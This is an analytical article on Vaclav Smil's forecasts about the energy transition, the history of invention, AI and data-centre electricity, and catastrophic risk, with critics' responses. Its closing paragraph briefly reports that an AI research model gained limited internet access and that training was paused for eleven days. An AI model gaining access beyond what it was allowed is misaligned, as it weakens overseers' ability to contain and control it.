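Steelmakers can use hydrogen instead of coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore (Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O), which takes about 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron. Smil expects the world to need 1.7 billion tonnes of iron for new steel in 2050, which would take 91 million tonnes of hydrogen. He adds 44 million tonnes for ammonia, although the chemical equation requires only about 36 million. Making his total of 135 million tonnes by splitting water would take about 6,750 TWh of electricity, nearly a quarter of what the world generated in 2022. Companies would also have to open a large hydrogen-based steelworks every three weeks from 2030 to 2050.

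The outlook for electricity is better. If demand grows as the International Energy Agency expects, and hydropower and nuclear plants supply a fifth of it, wind and solar output must rise 17-fold by 2050, or 10.5 per cent a year. In the decade to 2022, solar output grew by 29 per cent a year and wind by 15 per cent. Smil grants that the required rate looks manageable but expects it to become harder to sustain as the yearly additions grow.

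He concludes that zero carbon by 2050 is "highly unlikely", but he also writes that the world might get 60 or 65 per cent of the way. The Fraser Institute's summary omits this estimate. It also puts the new carbon-free energy needed at about 700 EJ, whereas Smil writes that almost 500 EJ of fossil energy would have to be replaced, and perhaps only 300 EJ if efficient electric machines take over much of the work. The institute's press release, *Renowned energy expert says Ottawa's 'net-zero' emissions plan impractical and unrealistic* (2024), used the essay to argue against the Canadian government's climate policy.

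### Falling costs

Barnard's main criticism in CleanTechnica is that the world does not have to replace the primary energy it now loses as waste heat. He could find no discussion of this by Smil, but the 2024 essay does discuss it. Smil notes that an electric car can go more than four times as far as a petrol car on the same energy, and he bases his lower figure of 300 EJ on this kind of saving. Even then, he calculates, the world would have to add carbon-free energy nearly six times as fast as it had since the mid-1990s. But that past rate is an average over 27 years, and wind and solar power grew so quickly that additions were much larger than the average by the end of the period.

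Barnard also argues that Smil underrates mass production. Factories had already made about three billion solar panels by 2020, and Barnard attributes most of the fall in their cost to this scale. Chris Goodall's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (Carbon Commentary, 2016) similarly argued that solar power would grow much faster than Smil allowed. Battery packs have also become cheaper, costing about 90 per cent less in 2023 than in 2010.

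Smil replies that the price of a solar panel leaves out the cost of making the supply reliable. He estimates that an Asian megacity running on renewable electricity might need up to 400 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a typhoon. The largest lithium-ion battery installation he could cite, at Moss Landing in California, held 3 gigawatt-hours. This gap in storage is a serious obstacle to a grid with no fossil fuels, but a much weaker reason to expect wind and solar to grow slowly before then, since Smil accepts that existing plants can cover shortfalls while wind and solar shares are low.

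Some of his critics' forecasts have also done badly. Barnard expected demand for natural gas to slow or decline and primary energy use to start shrinking soon, but the world used record amounts of both in 2024.

### The cost of doing nothing

Arno Kopecky, who profiled Smil in The Walrus, accepts that the transition is enormously difficult but objects that Smil counts the cost of decarbonising and ignores the cost of failing to. The 2024 essay is open to this criticism because it does not set any estimate of climate damage against the cost of the transition. Smil starts from McKinsey's 2022 estimate of $275 trillion by 2050 and adds 60 per cent because large projects usually overrun. The total is $440 trillion, which would take 20 to 25 per cent of rich countries' output each year.

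The total also overstates the burden, because people would have to replace many of their cars, boilers and power stations by 2050 anyway. McKinsey estimated total spending of $9.2 trillion a year, of which up to $3.5 trillion would be an increase over existing spending.

At a public lecture in Vancouver in September 2023, Kopecky asked Smil whether the Second World War had shown that societies can change very fast. Smil replied, "Where is the mortal danger?" He accepts that climate change is a real problem, but in a 2008 book he put the cost of moderate warming at "a trivial sum" for rich countries, drawing on the work of the economist William Nordhaus. That estimate supports his reply to Kopecky only for moderate warming in rich countries.

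### Sponsors and independence

The Vancouver lecture also drew criticism for its ties to the oil and gas industry. Resource Works, an advocacy group close to the extraction industries, organised it, and Shell, the gas producer Tourmaline and an association of oil and gas companies sponsored it. The president of Shell Canada hosted the questions afterwards. Kopecky calls Smil an unwitting spokesman for the industry. DeSmog, a website that tracks opposition to climate policy, lists his many articles and a 2010 book for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that has received money from ExxonMobil.

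Smil generally defends his independence by saying that he has "nothing to sell". His views do not always match the industry's. In Vancouver he called carbon capture "the stupidest solution", although Shell supports it, and in Scientific American he argued that energy prices should include environmental and health costs. Kopecky offers no evidence that the sponsors influenced the lecture, and the 82 per cent figure does not depend on who paid for the dinner. But oil and gas companies benefit when an audience hears how hard their products are to replace and little about the damage they do, and Smil's lecture had that emphasis. The Canadian Energy Centre, which promotes the country's oil and gas, has publicised his work for the same reason.

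### "Never been wrong"

Smil's mistake about the cost of solar power disproves his 2018 remark that he had never been wrong on the major issues, but several of his other judgements have held up well. He insisted for years that oil production was not about to peak, and New Energy World reports record oil use in 2023. In 2008 former US vice-president Al Gore urged the United States to get all its electricity from carbon-free sources within ten years, and Smil called the idea delusional. In 2018 coal and gas still generated 62 per cent of the country's electricity.

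Smil's forecast about electric cars was less accurate. In 2010 he called it a "myth" that the future belonged to them and recommended more efficient petrol engines. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. But cars last a long time, and only about 2 per cent of those on the road at the end of 2022 were of either type.

Smil has also changed his view of the future of fossil fuels without saying so. In a passage that Carbon Commentary quoted in 2016, he wrote that even a greatly accelerated shift could not reduce them to a minority of the world's energy supply by 2050. In 2024 he described a forecast of 48 per cent for 2050 as realistic, and his own upper estimate of progress would leave them with a smaller share than that.

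McKinsey (2025) reported in December that global emissions were still rising, as Smil had expected. Electricity generation has changed faster. In the first half of 2025, renewables generated more of the world's power than coal for the first time, according to the research group Ember.

In 2014 Smil claimed that renewable sources were rising no faster than earlier fuels had. The clearest test of this claim is his own measure, which tracks a source's growth from the point where it supplies 5 per cent of the world's primary energy. On his figures, wind and solar power had only just passed that point in 2022, when they supplied about 5.5 per cent, counted as the fuel they save. Their output grew by roughly 15 per cent a year over the next two years. At that rate they would reach 10 per cent in about 2027, some six years after passing 5 per cent, compared with fifteen years for coal.

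## Views on innovation and artificial intelligence up to 2026

Smil's view of artificial intelligence (AI) follows from a claim about the history of invention that he set out in 2005. He holds that the inventions that matter most to modern life date from 1867 to 1914, and that technical progress in general has not accelerated since, with the large exception of computing.

### The inventions of 1867 to 1914

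Smil made the historical case in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, Charles Parsons patented a steam turbine in 1884, Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven car in 1886, and Nikola Tesla patented an alternating-current motor in 1888. Chemists of the same period found cheap ways to make aluminium and ammonia. Smil calls these decades the Age of Synergy because the inventions made one another more useful, as lamps and motors did for generators.

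Jet engines, nuclear reactors and transistors came later, and Smil covered them in a second volume in 2006. His ranking also favours the earlier period, a bias that is hard to correct for, because inventions from the 1880s have had well over a century to become indispensable. Nobody in 2005 could judge which inventions of the 1990s would matter as much by 2110.

In *Invention and Innovation* (2023), Smil separates invention, which produces a new idea or device, from innovation, the much harder work of mastering it and putting it to use. Leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the refrigerants called CFCs all succeeded but later proved seriously harmful. Airships, nuclear power and supersonic flight never became as important as their supporters expected. Trains in vacuum tubes, cereals that supply their own nitrogen and nuclear fusion have still not arrived, although fusion research cost about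 $200 billion between 1950 and 2020. The publisher's description, reproduced in The Living Library's *Invention and Innovation*, mentions AI among the subjects of overpromising. The book came out in February 2023, so Smil must have finished it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The case for treating computing as an exception rests mostly on growth rates. *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a hostile review of the book in American Affairs, puts annual growth at about 35 per cent for computing over five decades and 1 to 2 per cent for crop yields, transport speeds and energy efficiency. Over fifty years, 2 per cent a year multiplies performance by 2.7, while 35 per cent multiplies it by about 3.3 million. (The review gives a ten-billion-fold improvement for microprocessors, which would require 58 per cent a year.) Engineers could keep shrinking the physical object that represents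 a number, but an airliner still has to push people through the air, and drag rises steeply with speed.

The reviewer accepts that progress outside computing is slow but blames society for it, as the investor Peter Thiel does. On this view, regulation and public alarm held back nuclear power more than physics did. Smil later conceded part of the point. When asked in 2026 why China builds reactors so much faster than the West, he attributed the difference to China's authoritarian government and to Western regulators, courts and local opposition rather than to technology.

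The reviewer also makes a good objection to predicting from past failures. The book's cover shows an 1829 cartoon that mocks inventors by depicting a vacuum train tube running to Bengal. It also mocks several other fantasies, most of which, including the aeroplane and the car, came true within a hundred years. An investor in 1829 had no obvious way to tell which would fail. Smil's nine cases show that confident promises often fail, but they can't show whether the promises made for AI will.

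Gates put the book on his 2023 holiday reading list. "Even when I disagree with him, I learn a lot from him," he wrote in his Gates Notes review, a line Penguin Random House uses to advertise the book. In 2016 he had objected to a similar argument by the economist Robert Gordon, who wrote that the digital revolution had affected little beyond entertainment and communication. Gates replied that it had changed how buyers and sellers find each other, how people model things before building them, and how scientists work together (Fortune, 2016). In an August 2026 memo, he went further and argued that AI would matter more than almost any earlier technical change, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

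If Gates is right, better computing should eventually speed up progress in other fields. Smil's growth rates are evidence against this for the past fifty years, when computers improved enormously but farms, engines and furnaces still improved by only 1 or 2 per cent a year. They are weaker evidence that AI won't speed up progress, because AI can do some of the research itself.

### *Speed*

Smil returned to the question in *Speed*, which came out in Britain in 2025 and in the United States in June 2026. His main example, given on Penguin's page for the book, is the mobile phone, which went from nothing to 90 per cent adoption in 19 years, between 1983 and 2002. Radio had taken 22 years, colour television 24 and microwave ovens 17.

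These figures are good evidence against the belief that people now take up every new device faster than their grandparents did. But they measure how quickly people buy a product, not how much it improves in that time. The first commercial mobile phone weighed almost 800 grams and cost about $4,000. By 2002 a phone fitted in a shirt pocket and most families could afford one.

Smil also shows that many machines reached their practical top speed early. Cars reached theirs in the 1930s, and airliners have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, while their engines became roughly 2 per cent more efficient each year. In *Faster, faster!*, a review of the book for Dialogue Review, the management consultant Piers Cain welcomes Smil's attack on "dubious grand generalizations" about acceleration. He suggests that AI may be an exception, though he credits Smil with asking how long any exception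 can last. Kirkus Reviews is more critical in *Speed*, faulting Smil for piling up figures without drawing more than basic conclusions from them.

### "Innovation with grains of salt"

Smil's published remarks on AI are few, partly because he had stopped giving interviews to journalists by the time The Walrus profiled him. He took up the subject directly in *Innovation with grains of salt*, an essay he wrote in 2024 for the Swiss bank Pictet. In it, he describes the claims for AI as more exaggerated than those for medicine or clean energy.

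His main target is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked for Google. Kurzweil predicts a "singularity" by 2045, when machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence and technical change will become extremely rapid. He also expects AI to master the biology of cells, so that between 2029 and 2035 the risk of death will stop rising with age for people with healthy habits. Smil mostly ridicules these predictions, joking that anyone who hangs on until 2029 will have eternal life. He admits that most talk about AI is less extreme than Kurzweil's, but he still calls it "supernaïve hype".

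Smil responds in more detail to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that AI would save the world and could improve everything people care about. He asks readers to list what they care about and consider what AI will do for each item in five or ten years. His own list includes the elimination of nuclear weapons, the economic development of Africa and an end to malnutrition. He does not expect language models, the systems behind chatbots, to transform society, crime or politics, but suggests they might write personalised rejection letters or draw cartoons in the style of Picasso.

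By December 2026 AI had done far more than that. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (October 2026). Microsoft AI reported in "Building Medical Superintelligence" (October 2026) that its system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials.

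Other results are closer to what Smil would expect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). In medicine, AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but any drug must still be tested in patients over time. A drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI entered its final stage of trials in September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years, according to the company's "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3..." (September 2026).

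Smil's description of 2024 as "just a version of the world of 1974" still holds for heavy industry two years later. Blast furnaces make most new steel, rotary kilns make cement, farmers depend on synthetic nitrogen, and diesel engines power large ships. AI has visibly changed one kind of transport. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). These taxis need as much steel and energy as other cars.

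AI's results in mathematics and programming don't contradict Smil's history of invention, because AI belongs to the field he exempts. They do undercut his view of what AI can do. His list of problems, which includes hunger and nuclear weapons, is also a strange test for a technology. By his own account, hunger comes mainly from poverty and inequality, and eliminating nuclear weapons would require governments to agree to give them up. Neither antibiotics nor the electric motor would pass this test. The list does, however, answer Andreessen's sweeping promises.

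In the essay, Smil mistakenly writes that by 2023 American life expectancy had fallen to its lowest level in two decades. It was lowest in 2021, at 76.4 years, and had recovered to 78.4 by 2023.

### Electricity for data centres

In early 2026 Smil discussed AI's energy use in a webinar for the Bankinter Foundation, a Spanish organisation that studies innovation. The foundation's written account, *The Energy Reality Behind AI's Big Promises*, mostly paraphrases him, so the wording and some of the figures may not be his. For example, it gives nuclear power's share of the world's electricity as about 12 per cent, but the actual share is about 9 per cent.

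Smil cited forecasts that data centres would need about 50 GW of new electrical capacity in the United States by 2030 and about 100 GW worldwide. He compared 1 GW to the constant consumption of a city of a million people in a rich country. That works out at 8,760 kWh per person a year, a reasonable figure for such a country. Data centres drawing 50 GW all year would use 438 TWh, about a tenth of annual US electricity generation.

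The International Energy Agency expects less growth than Smil's worldwide figure of 100 GW seems to imply. In November 2026 it projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 TWh in 2030 ("IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030", Asianet Newsable, November 2026), up from about 485 TWh in 2025 ("AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds", Enlit World, April 2026). The increase of 515 TWh a year equals an average demand of 59 GW, and AI accounts for about three-quarters of it, or 44 GW. However, Smil's figure measures capacity, and data centres do not draw their full capacity all the time. The two forecasts would agree if the new data centres ran at an average of 59 per cent of capacity.

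The increase in data centres' electricity use is modest on a world scale. Ember found that solar generation alone grew by about 470 TWh in 2024, nearly as much as data centres are expected to add in five years. However, solar panels produce nothing at night, and many are far from the data centres. Smil stressed that the new demand is concentrated near large cities, especially on the American East Coast, and that the United States has no truly national grid. The agency's findings support him. It reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now supply, and that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are also slowing growth. Energy therefore limits where and how soon companies can build, but the agency still expects consumption to double.

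Smil regarded gas turbines as the quickest source of new power because companies could order them in many sizes and install them within months. This was optimistic, since by 2025 the main manufacturers of large turbines already had years of orders to fill. The foundation's account is also inconsistent about fuel. It lists a gas shortage as one limit on this option, but later reports Smil as saying that the world has plenty of oil and gas for anyone who can pay.

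He had little hope of quick help from small modular reactors, which are low-output nuclear reactors designed to be built in factories and installed in numbers. None was operating commercially in the West. In Pictet's *Vaclav Smil on overhyped inventions, category errors and missed opportunities*, an earlier interview, he recalled hearing the physicist Alvin Weinberg talk about such reactors in 1982. According to the foundation, Smil calculated that "thousands" of them, at about 50 megawatts each, would be needed to supply 50 gigawatts. The correct number is 1,000, or 2,000 for the worldwide 100 gigawatts. The larger model under construction at Darlington in Ontario produces 300 megawatts, so 167 of them would supply 50 gigawatts. Since the first is due only around 2030, Smil's doubt about quick help is right even though the number is too high.

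Restarting old reactors would not fill the gap either. American companies plan to reopen three, at Palisades, Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold, which together have a capacity of about 2.2 GW, less than 5 per cent of the 50 GW.

Smil does not expect commercial fusion power before 2045. In 2022 a fusion reaction at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California released about 3.15 megajoules, more than the 2.05 megajoules that lasers had delivered to the fuel. But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment returned about 1 per cent of the energy it used. Smil judges progress by ITER, the international reactor project in France, which he expects to be fully operating between 2035 and 2040.

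He also doubted that all the forecast demand would appear. He said that computing would become more efficient by an unknown amount, that forecasts more than a year or two ahead were speculative, and that a significant part of the expected demand was hype. So far demand has kept up with the forecasts. The International Energy Agency estimated consumption at about 415 TWh in 2024. Consumption then grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and would have to grow by a little under 16 per cent a year to reach 1,000 TWh by 2030. These figures do not show whether the electricity went to anything useful.

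When asked which uses of AI deserved priority, Smil chose health and long-term care, including diagnosis, hospital management and clinical trials. He put cutting food waste second and thought trivial uses should not compete for scarce energy. He was more positive about AI here than in the Pictet essay, where he could think of few uses for it.

His last piece of advice was to "use less". He said that food takes about 30 per cent of the world's energy and that people waste about 40 per cent of the food, which would mean that 12 per cent of all energy goes into food nobody eats. That is about 73 EJ of the roughly 610 EJ of primary energy the world uses. The extra data-centre demand to 2030 is about one-fifteenth of that, or 5 EJ, counted as the fuel needed to generate the electricity. The 12 per cent is probably too high, because Smil blamed the waste on cheap food in rich countries, and poorer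 ones may waste less. The comparison still shows that AI is a small part of the world's energy problem. It is less useful to a power company in Virginia, since most of the energy in wasted food is diesel, gas and fertiliser used elsewhere.

### Catastrophic risk

Smil has written at length about disasters that could change the course of civilisation, which he calls "fatal discontinuities". In *The Next 50 Years*, Smil (2005) estimated the likelihood of natural disasters, viral pandemics and "transformational wars", and compared them with other risks that people do not choose. He expanded the paper into a book, *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2008), which also covers terrorism and slower changes in energy, politics and the environment.

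Much of this work relies on how often such events have happened. If an event occurs at random once every T years on average, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − e^(−t/T). Four or five influenza pandemics, depending on the definition, began between 1889 and 2008, or one every 24 to 30 years. The formula gives an 81 to 88 per cent chance of another within fifty years. Smil put the chance at close to 100 per cent, according to Martin Lewis's review "Predicting the future" in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

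A new influenza pandemic began in 2009, within a year of the book's publication, but it was mild. Smil was right to rank pandemics as a far greater risk than asteroids and volcanoes, though he wrongly expected influenza to cause the worst one. A coronavirus killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

In *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, an excerpt from the book, Smil writes that deliberate violence has killed more people than natural catastrophes and epidemics combined. The sociologist Charles Perrow, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2009), reports that Smil saw nuclear war and pandemic influenza as the two most likely cataclysms and thought that people could substantially reduce the risk of both.

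The 2005 paper does not list AI among its dangers, and none of the book's chapter or section headings mention it, although one section is titled "Imaginable surprises". Smil also does not discuss AI as a danger in the Pictet essay or in the foundation's account of the webinar, and neither text mentions alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In his 2026 memo, by contrast, Gates warns of new cyber and biological risks and of systems that people might struggle to control.

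Past frequencies can't be used to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. Lewis criticised the book on these grounds, arguing that Smil paid too little attention to events that nobody can yet imagine. But Enzo Ferrara points out in his 2010 review, also titled *Global Catastrophes and Trends*, that the book does include catastrophes that had never happened, such as nuclear war. Smil could therefore have assessed AI in the same way, by asking how a disaster might come about and what would prevent it. One piece of evidence for such an assessment is OpenAI's disclosure, in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), that it had stopped training its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet.
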